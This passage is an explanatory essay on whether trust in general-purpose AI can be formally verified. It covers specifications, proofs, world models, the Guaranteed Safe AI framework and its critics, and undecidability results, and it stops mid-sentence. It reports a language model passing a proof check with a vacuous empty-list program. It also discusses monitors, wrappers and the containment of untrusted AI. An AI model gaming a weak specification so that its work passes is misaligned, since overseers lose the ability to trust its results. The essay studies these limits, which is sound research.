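# Can trust in general-purpose AI be formally verified, or is the specification problem unsolvable in general?

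## What verified trust is, and what a specification has to do

Formal verification means using machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a computer system, or a model of one, meets a specification. A specification is a precise statement, normally in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to Alan Turing in 1950 and attributes its continued niche status to its needing much more human labour than programming. Verified trust is reliance on a system because of such a proof, rather than because it passed its tests or its maker has a good reputation.

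People disagree about whether verified trust can extend to general-purpose AI. A general-purpose system accepts open-ended tasks in settings that its makers did not list in advance. Some argue that nobody can write a specification for such tasks, so there would be nothing to prove the system correct against. An example where people can write a specification helps in judging that argument, and the usual one is sorting. *Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on a language whose compiler uses a language model to turn specifications into code, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language.

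### Specifying a sorting routine

A first specification for a routine that sorts a list of numbers might require only that the output be in order: for any two positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]. A routine that always returns the empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. So does a routine that always returns 1, 2, 3. A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that wrong behaviour also satisfies it.

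The repair is to add that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times:

- for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j];
- for every value x, count(x, out) = count(x, in).

The specification has to count how many times each value appears. If it only checked which values appear, it would accept 1, 3 as the output for the input 3, 1, 3, even though one 3 is missing. With both conditions in place, each input has exactly one correct output, and the programmer can still choose any method of producing it.

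Specifications of this kind usually have a precondition, which limits the inputs for which the program has to work, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. One precondition of sorting is easy to overlook. The comparison "≤" must put any two items in a definite order, which it does for whole numbers but not for every kind of data. The standard in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) is that every correct program satisfies the whole specification and every incorrect one violates it.

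A specification can miss that standard by being too strict as well as too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that write specifications, gives the example of finding the first place where a value occurs in an ordered list. One faulty precondition requires strictly increasing numbers, which excludes legitimate lists with repeats. Another checks only the list's length, so it accepts unordered lists. A faulty postcondition doesn't allow the answer "not found".

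A proof does not catch errors like these. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was meant to describe a routine that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required, for every x, that x be in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The model wrote a program that always returns the empty list. The proof checker accepted it, because both sides of the "if and only if" are false for an empty result. Any sorted selection of the input's items without repeats would also have passed. The researchers inspected a small random sample of the successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak.

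Even the repaired sorting specification omits some things users may want, such as limits on running time and memory. A program could satisfy it and still be too slow for a user who needs an answer within a millisecond. In *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq*, Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat (2026) prove three versions of one sorting method correct, but their proofs don't cover running time, and they describe the first version as very inefficient. The specification gap is the difference between what the written specification requires and what people want from the system. For sorting, this gap is small and easy to list.

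### Proof, proof checker and trusted base

Insertion sort is simple enough to show what a proof adds. The routine sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and puts that item back in front of the first larger one, or at the end if there is none. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty input gives an empty output, which meets both conditions. If the routine works for every list of length n, then given a list of length n + 1, it sorts the last n items correctly. When it puts the remaining item back, everything to the left is no larger and everything to the right is larger, so the list is in order. The count of that value rises by one and the other counts stay the same. The routine therefore works for length n + 1, and so for every length.

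Tests cannot establish that conclusion. A list of ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible values, about 2 × 10⁹⁶, and lists may be longer. Bursuc and colleagues note that test cases can typically show that bugs are present but not that they are absent. Their examples include a security hole in Bash, a standard component of Unix systems, that went unnoticed through 25 years of use. But tests can catch errors that a faulty specification allows. The file with the faulty duplicate-removal specification also held a sample test whose expected answer was 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123, and the empty list would have failed it.

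A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from a fixed set of rules, regardless of where the proof came from. Rocq (formerly Coq), the system Drămnesc and colleagues used, does this checking in a small kernel, so users have to trust only the kernel and not the much larger body of software that helps them find proofs. Finding a proof can take real effort even for sorting, where proving that the output contains the same items as the input is often more involved than proving that it is in order. Checking a proof takes little effort by comparison. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for controlling powerful AI through proof, cites a 300-line Python checker for general mathematics whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI system can therefore supply the proof, as long as it has no influence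 over the checker.

A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proving. For the sorting routine, this includes the checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the assumption that the processor and memory work as their makers describe, and the specification. A fault in any of these can undermine the proof's guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

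Engineers can shrink most of the trusted base, for instance by proving the compiler correct as well. They can't do the same for the specification, because no proof connects a formal statement to a wish that nobody has put in formal terms. Engineers call the work of making the two match validation. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, distinguishes validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"). Its "verification" also covers testing, while formal verification is the part that ends in a proof. Proof can still help with validation. Had someone tried to prove that the duplicate-removal specification allows only one output per input, the attempt would have failed and exposed the mistake.

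### From a program to the world

The sorting specification concerns only inputs and outputs, so it needs no description of anything outside the computer. If a hospital uses the routine to list waiting patients by an urgency score, the proof covers only the order of the list. Whether the sickest patient sees a doctor first depends on how good the score is, on the staff who read the screen and on much else. A proof about that outcome would need a mathematical description of all these things, which is called a world model.

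Tegmark and Omohundro wanted guarantees of this larger kind. The basic unit of their proposal is the provably compliant system: software, hardware or a social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. Its software would be proof-carrying code, an idea they take from George Necula's work of 1998, in which a program comes with a proof that the receiving machine can check. They divide the job into four steps:

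1. discovering the algorithms and knowledge required;
2. writing the specification;
3. writing code to meet it;
4. proving that the code does.

They would have AI do the discovery, coding and proving, while humans stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions. The resulting programs would mostly be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. AI would help rewrite what the networks have learned as ordinary code. Special hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

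Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that this is the only path to controllable AI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof in that theory. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This is persuasive once someone has formally stated the property and modelled the machine. However, it does not help anyone state the property, and it puts no practical limit on the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier ones, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

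A year later, both men and fifteen co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which turned the idea into a general framework. A British research programme builds on this framework, and critics have attacked nearly every part of it. It has three components, and a claim about the real world requires all of them.

The world model must predict what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. It must cover all the future effects that matter to the specification, and where feasible it should err towards including too many possibilities. Only some of the uncertainty will have known probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options from no model, through a machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. People are particularly difficult to model, since it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour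 that is both accurate and legible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the model contain a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the guarantee to hold for every behaviour in those sets.

The safety specification then has to state, in the terms of that world model, which effects are acceptable and at what level of risk. The most ambitious specification would be one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Engineers already routinely write more modest ones by hand, covering limited properties of automatic controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the work gets harder as settings become more open-ended. They give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which is hard to specify because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what harm is. The framework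 can still be useful without a complete specification, because a condition may be sufficient for safety without being necessary, so that it forbids some harmless actions along with the dangerous ones.

The last component, the verifier, has to prove that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, give a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. Ordinary testing, even when standardised, provides one of the weakest forms of assurance.

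A guarantee "relative to the world model" may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower limit is only about 37%. To keep it at 99% over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million. The framework therefore includes monitors to detect signs that the model has failed and a backup system to take over when it has.

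### Three claims and three senses of "intractable"

The position that verified trust has little to offer general-purpose AI combines three claims:

1. No complete specification exists for open-ended tasks.
2. Verified trust will therefore stay narrow.
3. It will also stay costly, so that finance, healthcare and defence will be its main buyers.

The lack of a complete specification makes verification narrow only if incomplete specifications are not worth proving anything about. The requirement that nobody logs in without credentials covers very little of what a computer does, but it applies to almost every computer. So "narrow" may mean that proofs cover few properties or that they cover few systems, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

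Verification takes labour, both to find proofs and to write and validate specifications. AI has already helped with finding proofs. Bursuc and colleagues report that, on a set of 782 small programs, the best single language model could complete the verification of 68% in June 2024 and 89% about a year later. Those programs already had specifications, so the test didn't measure the work of writing and validating them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of that work to be shared across many systems, since a good specification can be reused.

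"Intractable", a word that comes up often in this dispute, is also ambiguous. It can mean that a problem is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. It can mean that the problem is computationally hard, so an algorithm exists but the number of steps it needs grows explosively with the size of the case. Or it can mean that solving the problem costs more than the people who want the answer can or will pay.

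An undecidability result rules out a single method that works for all programs. Someone who wants to prove one sorting routine correct does not need such a method, and can rewrite the routine until a proof succeeds. Conversely, a decidable question can be infeasible to answer. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory states. Examining them all could in principle settle a question about the machine, but there are far too many to examine in practice.

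Hardness results usually concern the worst case. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but that splitting a proof of length 2n into two halves cuts the search from 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 50, this reduces about 10³⁰ candidates to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Not every proof splits this way, but programmers tend to build software from parts they can reason about separately. Unlike a theorem, the expense of verification depends on wages and tools and can change within a year.

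All three senses apply most naturally to a question already stated in formal terms. Whether open-ended tasks have a complete specification concerns the earlier step of putting a task in formal terms. Proving that checking is undecidable would not show that a task lacks a complete specification, and making proofs easier to produce would not provide one.

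## The argument that most tasks have no specification to prove

The case against verified trust for general-purpose systems comes largely from people who build verified software or tools for checking programs, and most of them like formal verification. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Most software has no precise specification that its makers and users agree on.
2. Tasks that involve other people follow rules that people interpret case by case.
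3. A guarantee about physical effects needs a world model, and science cannot supply a good enough one for the most serious risks.
4. Anyone who offers a world model must still show that it matches the world, which is as hard as the original problem.
5. AI will make proofs cheap without doing the same for specifications and world models.

None of these authors defends all five premises. Some are claims that something cannot exist, and others are only claims that nobody has produced it yet, so a reply that works against one may not work against another.

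### Compilers and browsers

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that precise specifications are rare. Galois carries out formal verification for clients, and the essay's author expresses a love of the subject in a companion piece, *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*.

The essay contrasts compilers with web browsers. A compiler's specification takes one line. Let P be a program to which the programming language gives a definite meaning, and let C(P) be its translation into machine instructions. The translation may do only what the original could have done:

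behaviours(C(P)) ⊆ behaviours(P)

The language definition, which determines what P may do, can be as long as a book, but programmers and compiler writers need one anyway. Engineers have built a verified compiler, CompCert. Nobody has verified GCC, a much larger compiler, and Galois attributes that to cost alone.

A browser has no comparable specification. It displays pages, runs other people's programs, stores passwords and copes with badly written pages, and no simple relation between input and output describes all of this. Galois sees reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for browsers, word processors or even the PDF format.

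In Galois' experience, useful specifications are mathematically simple, easy to reason with and confined to a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Formal verification has succeeded in areas with specifications like these: compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems).

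Other systems tend to have many informal specifications that contradict one another. A client may give Galois two slides, or 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois finds that the system doesn't match the document, the client may answer that the difference doesn't matter, or that the design changed six months ago. Clients often don't know whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, because they have never had to decide.

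PDF is the essay's best evidence, because it should be an easy format to specify. The PDF Association maintains a standard, and many programs implement it. But a user who can't open a file tends to blame the program, so every program repairs faulty files in its own way, and two programs may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but most are in between, and nobody can say whether those are good or bad. Galois spent several years formalizing the format in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The resulting specification matched neither what existing programs do nor what Galois thinks they should do.

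This is good evidence that skilled people can work for years without agreeing on a specification, but weaker evidence that none can exist. Anyone could specify a strict reader that rejects every file outside the standard, but users who want their faulty files to open would use a different one. The obstacle is a conflict between people's interests, which a dominant company or a regulator could in principle settle. Galois also notes that the systems we can specify today are specifiable only because of half a century's work on the tools, so more may become specifiable.

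The essay's claim concerns complete specifications, and partial ones are much easier to find. The compiler for the programming language Rust guarantees that a program written in its safe subset makes no memory errors, whatever else the program does. That property is as useful in a browser as in a sorting routine. Galois accepts that most systems obey some formal specification in their core functions, and that the specification is less clear outside the core.

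Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, agrees with much of this but still wants more verification. Dougherty defends modest specifications, especially for pure functions such as sorting, which turn an input into an output and affect nothing else. Dougherty does not propose writing human values as a formula and proving an AI system correct, because a capable system would exploit the formula's errors. Dougherty would instead verify software that guards important machines, such as SSH, the usual program for logging in to remote computers. An untrusted AI system could also work behind an interface that accepts only code with a proof that it meets a specification written by people. Such proofs do not narrow the specification gap, so Dougherty treats them as one layer of defence among several.

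### Rules that people interpret

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), written after a 2021 workshop of British researchers, sets out ten open problems in specifying autonomous systems such as driverless cars and care robots. It defers the question of formal languages until researchers better understand what trustworthiness requires.

Their clearest examples come from driving. Under the UK Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. An engineer could replace "cutting in" with a number, such as a gap of less than two seconds to the car behind. In slow, dense traffic, that limit might rule out manoeuvres that any examiner would pass, and on ice it might permit dangerous ones. Adding conditions to cover these cases would create new ones. Under the Code, drivers also should not pull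 out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car obeys that rule depends partly on the other driver, so the specification must include assumptions about other people.

Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can still convert provisions of the Highway Code into formal expressions that software checks automatically. The conversion loses some of the judgement that human drivers apply, and it is unclear how much that loss will matter to people.

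No system can satisfy every definition of fairness, because some of them conflict. However, a single precise definition could still serve as a specification once someone with the authority to choose it had done so. Change over time is a separate problem. Existing standards for aircraft software assume that engineers can settle the requirements before the system enters service, which doesn't suit a system that keeps learning. Makers may also have to change the specification of a perfectly safe system if the public loses trust in it.

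Conflicts between aims are easier to handle. A driverless car crossing a busy market square is safest if it waits until the way is clear, but then it may never cross. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), which defends the framework of world model, specification and verifier, suggests specifying safety and performance separately. The safety specification lists states the system must avoid, and a second specification sets out what it should achieve, so nobody has to write down everything people want from it. The car must never touch a pedestrian and should reach the far side, so it may creep forward as long as it can always stop in time.

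Ammann does not extend this to conversation, saying that natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety "seems intractable". This is a judgement about prospects rather than a theorem, but it is still a large concession because chatbots are the most familiar general-purpose systems.

### Physics, biology and missing measurements

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that bugs in the Perseverance rover's landing software would not make it fail on Mars. They proved nothing about the descent itself or the effects of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If the sources of risk are additive, perfect software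 would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson adds that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

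Steve Omohundro, co-author of the manifesto for provably safe systems, replied in the discussion under Dickson's essay that physicists do have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience. One critic answered that someone who knew only those laws could not work out in detail how water freezes under pressure, since knowing the laws doesn't help if using them takes an impossible amount of computation.

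Omohundro had a better answer, which is that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. His example is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, then m·x″ = −k·x, and the total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy stays constant, because its rate of change is v(m·x″ + k·x) = 0. Since ½mv² is never negative, |x| can never exceed √(2E/k). An engineer who knows that the energy is at most 1 joule and the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre can conclude, without knowing the mass's starting position or speed, that it will never move more than 10 centimetres from the resting point.

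So a guarantee is sometimes possible without complete data about starting conditions, but it requires some quantity that stays within known limits. A participant in the discussion doubted that anyone would find such a quantity for a complex neural network. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems will be hard to predict, and proposed limiting what they can do.

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson is that engineers choose what they build, and can design systems suited to proof. Bridge builders already have rules, equations and tables of materials, and they know where these apply. Omohundro would encode this knowledge in Lean, a language with a proof checker, so that an AI system could prove that each bridge design follows the rules. AI would also do much of the encoding by translating manuals and textbooks into formal language, a process researchers call autoformalization.

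The proof would show that the design follows the rules, so the bridge would be about as reliable as the rules. A critic objected that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could easily design one that complied, because the rules are written for honest engineers. Omohundro agreed that current practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries and called for stricter standards. Formalizing what engineers know seems feasible, but it won't reveal how a structure fails under a kind of attack nobody has studied.

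Another participant, who favours programs that carry their own proofs, said a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but that it would be harder to prove it never triggers an undiscovered bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The requests that trigger the bug may look ordinary. A specification could forbid all contact with other machines, which would make many programs useless. Otherwise it would have to describe those machines, including faults that nobody has found. The participant thought it would be much harder still to prove that a piece of DNA poses no threat to human biology.

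### What a proof about DNA would have to state

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design should synthesize only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Taken literally, the proof would have to establish that for every sequence s that the machine makes, every use u, every person h and every time t up to some limit:

not Harm(s, u, h, t)

To prove that a genetic sequence is harmless, someone would first have to define harm, including whether a therapy that cures most patients and injures a few counts as harmful. The proof would also need a world model that predicts what each use of the sequence does to each person. The uses would include building a virus from the sequence and, as Dickson notes, inserting it into a human cell with gene-editing tools. The people would differ in age, health and past infections.

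Biology is a long way from such a model. Dickson describes a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating one for a year at that level of detail would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were as small as the minimal one. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says such a model would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a program-testing tool with about a million users, calls formal verification a valuable part of a wider portfolio.

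These are strong reasons to think that nobody will produce such a proof soon, but they don't show that the biological part of the specification is impossible in principle. Defining harm is a separate difficulty, which more knowledge of biology would not remove.

Ammann proposes a narrower property. To infect someone, a virus has to enter a cell. One could therefore take every protein p that the sequence encodes and every protein q on the surface of human cells, model each pair within a tiny patch of cell membrane, and require:

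not Entry(p, q)

If a sequence encoded ten proteins and human cells had 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, which is far less work than simulating a body. The test is cautious, and Ammann accepts that it would also block some helpful gene therapies. But the proof would assume that the list of surface proteins is complete, that proteins don't need to act in larger groups, and that the model never misses a case of entry. The proof would also cover only infection. A gene for a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone, and gene-editing tools can carry a sequence into a cell without using the proteins it encodes. Ammann says the wider defence system built on this test is beyond current capabilities.

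Omohundro gave another version in the discussion under Ammann's reply. A biosafety board draws up a list W of permitted sequences, and the machine must satisfy a simple rule:

if the machine makes s, then s is in W

This specification contains no biology, and a program can check it by comparing sequences. The proof assumes that the machine's hardware works as described and resists tampering, and that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. Dickson considers this last assumption a serious obstacle because checking it would take intensive physical inspection. Ammann would rely on cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

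The board would still have to use ordinary scientific evidence to judge which sequences are harmless, and researchers would need its approval for each new sequence. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic judgement of safety. Their 2023 wording suggested otherwise, and the critics' objections to an automatic judgement succeed. The objections about biology don't apply to the list, because its proof covers only who may make which sequences.

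### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that the framework of world model, specification and verifier moves the problem without solving it, because its advocates still have to convince others that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds prefers direct threat modelling, which means listing possible dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't arise.

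Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct although it doesn't give the temperature. The aim is a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything that could really happen and possibly more. If R is the set of real behaviours, M the set that the model allows and S the set that the specification accepts, the reasoning is:

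if R ⊆ M and M ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S

The proof establishes that M lies within S, but it is still an assumption about the world that R lies within M. Making M larger makes that assumption safer but the proof harder to find, and once M extends beyond S, no proof exists.

Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program tries to construct a controller that meets this specification. With no assumptions about the surroundings, the program has to allow for walls that move and strike the robot, so it reports that no controller can work. Once an engineer adds the assumption that walls stay still, the program finds one. A person giving instructions to another person would never think to mention this. The assumption could also make the model wrong, for example in a warehouse with sliding partitions.

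In the discussion under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative enough to prove something useful, and asked for a demonstration. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. As Ammann says, the model has no certified limit on its error, so the example is evidence that simple models can be useful, but it doesn't demonstrate that they can be sound.

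Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system in use, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if one had a guarantee. This objection fails because the proof assumes that its model is accurate, and the monitor checks that assumption. Monitoring works best where the system has a safe state to fall back on. In one design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. Engineers have to show only that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two, so the model has to be accurate only over a short time. A factory can switch to a backup in this way, but a backup can't recall a message that millions of people have already read.

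How useful this approach is for general-purpose AI depends on how many tasks it fits. Ammann recommends it for non-chaotic areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and expects many narrow applications to add up to broad coverage. One reader asked what share of economically valuable work this would include, but Ammann gives no estimate in the essay. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that they are needed.

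### Proving a whole system at once

A software proof relies on descriptions of the compiler and the processor, which are further specifications that could be wrong. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay by a builder of verified systems, argues that a larger proof can leave fewer specifications to trust.

Suppose one proof shows that an application meets its specification if the programming language follows rules L. A second shows that the compiler implements L on any machine that follows rules M, and a third shows that the processor follows M if its circuits behave as described. Together, the three prove that the application meets its specification if the circuits behave as described. L and M no longer appear in the conclusion, so an auditor doesn't have to read them. Only the application's specification and the description of the circuits remain in the trusted base.

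Errors in L can do damage when engineers leave the proofs separate. In C, reading the 101st item of a 100-item array is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may do anything with the program, including removing its safety checks. Engineers might prove the application correct assuming that such a read returns a harmless default value, and prove the compiler correct assuming that it never happens. Both proofs would succeed, but the combined system could still fail. If the engineers join the proofs within one proof system, the mismatch prevents them from proving the final theorem.

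The essay's author has done this on a small scale. A single proof covers all the digital parts of an internet-controlled lightbulb, from the application down to a processor on a reconfigurable chip. The proof for a later garage-door opener covers only the software, but it includes a cryptographic protocol that lets only the holder of a particular private key open the door.

These projects show that moving a problem can be progress, because each extension replaces an assumption with a proof. This approach works as long as engineers can describe the next layer exactly, as they can with compilers and processors. The next layer around the garage-door opener is a household, which is hard to describe exactly because, for example, somebody may steal the key. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* accepts that the top-level specification will remain difficult to get right. Its method removes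 errors between layers but would not help Galois specify a browser.

### What AI would have to supply

Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs but saw little sign that it would soon help with world models. Experts have put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping, and Dickson doubted that even a large number of AI systems at expert human level would quickly make much difference. Dickson made this near-term forecast in 2024, and progress in AI is more likely to undermine it than any of Dickson's other arguments.

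Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a world model and to find surprising cases that a draft specification would allow. People would review the results so that a faulty or hostile assistant could not introduce errors unnoticed. This would help the Galois client who had never considered some unusual behaviour, because judging a concrete case is easier than foreseeing it, but it would not settle a disagreement between two clients who want different things.

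A comment in the discussion of *Rewrite all the code all the time* suggests that the world may become easier to specify, because businesses have an economic reason to simplify the activities they automate. As these simplified areas spread and merge, collecting unambiguous requirements should become much easier. Warehouses with fixed walls and marked lanes fit this prediction. The prediction is less convincing for medical advice or conversation, where the complexity comes from the people using the service.

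Omohundro would go further and use powerful AI only to solve formally stated problems, with a proof for each answer. He thinks this would be enough for any problem that people want solved. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. Restricting AI to giving answers would also be unstable, because a user can repeatedly ask the system which action to take next and feed its answers to a robot. And a system that accepts only formal problems cannot take on tasks that nobody has managed to formalize, which the argument's premise says are most tasks.

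Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because no AI system can determine what people should want. Galois still has some hope, because programming is also a way of saying precisely what one wants. Programming is very difficult, but better tools have made it accessible to hundreds of millions of people, and Galois thinks the same might happen with specification.

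## What the theorems on checking AI systems rule out

Several theorems limit what anyone can check about an AI system, even when the specification is complete and precise. They show that some questions about such systems are undecidable and that others are computationally hard. Each theorem applies to a class of systems, so its importance for general-purpose AI depends on whether engineers can pick a smaller class that is easier to check and still useful.

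### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, if at least one program has that property and at least one lacks it. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, such as never printing the password, rather than how its text reads, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

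The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Suppose an algorithm H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, H is wrong whichever output it gives.

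A similar argument covers safety. Take any program P and any input x, and write a program Q that does two things:

1. run P on x, without letting anything P produces reach the outside;
2. print a forbidden output.

Q reaches the second step exactly when P stops on x, so Q is safe exactly when P never stops on x. An algorithm that correctly judged the safety of every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

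In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use this argument with "harm humans" as the forbidden output. They suppose that a perfect set of control rules already exists, so their argument doesn't depend on specification being difficult. They also assume that a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human, can run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the same restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics or climate change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that they proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

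The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't identify a useful AI system that nobody can check. They argue that designers would write a superintelligence in a language that can express any algorithm, but programmers write sorting routines in such languages too, and can prove them correct. They also assume that a checker must simulate the program, but a proof by induction can show that insertion sort works on lists of every length without running it.

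### A wrapper that is safe by construction

Engineers can avoid the halting problem by changing the program instead of analysing it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a wrapper around a model M. A judge function J examines each input i together with the model's output. If J disapproves, the wrapper W replaces the output with a fixed one that J is known to approve:

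- W(i) = M(i) if J approves M(i);
- W(i) = the fixed output otherwise.

In both cases J approves the output, so W is safe by J's standard whatever M does. The same method makes Q safe, because a wrapper can block the forbidden output even if nobody ever learns whether P stops.

The wrapper takes extra running time, and users get the fixed output whenever J rejects an answer. Someone also has to write J, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty. To block a particular password, J only has to search for it, but a rule such as "no harmful advice" requires a definition of harm. Separate theorems concern the limits of such definitions.

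An agent runs a language model repeatedly and feeds its outputs back in, so it may never finish. A harmful action may also consist of steps that look harmless one at a time, so J would have to examine the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, but this would also cut off some useful long tasks.

A guarantee that a system halts makes its other properties decidable only if its inputs also have a limited length, contrary to the claim that halting is enough. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program P for n steps, and prints a forbidden output if P has stopped by then and "OK" otherwise. It always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when P never stops, so a general method for checking its safety would solve the halting problem. If inputs are L bits long, a checker could in principle try all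 2ᴸ of them, but even for a short message there are far too many to try in practice.

Restricting the inputs alone doesn't help, because Q takes no input. Weakening the property can help. Anyone can find out whether Q prints something forbidden in its first million steps by running it that long, but they won't learn what it does after that. A checker can also enforce a rule about a program's text, such as a ban on instructions that open network connections, but that rule would exclude programs that use the network harmlessly.

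The same pattern appears in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders that read a text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. The problem is to determine whether any text would make a given encoder accept. This is undecidable if the text can be of any length and the precision of the calculations can grow with it. It is decidable if the text has a maximum length or if each number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. For real systems, the obstacle is therefore the number of steps required, which is extremely large in the worst cases and provably exponential in some. Sälzer and colleagues note that their results don't rule out methods that sometimes fail to reach an answer.

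### Why verifying neural networks is NP-hard

A ReLU, a common kind of artificial neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Verifying a network of ReLUs means checking whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

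The proof translates a logic puzzle into a network. Guy Katz and colleagues published a version in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired some errors in it. The puzzle, called 3SAT, is to choose true or false for each letter so that every bracket contains at least one true statement:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The network has an input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − a. If s is the sum of the three terms in a bracket, the network computes

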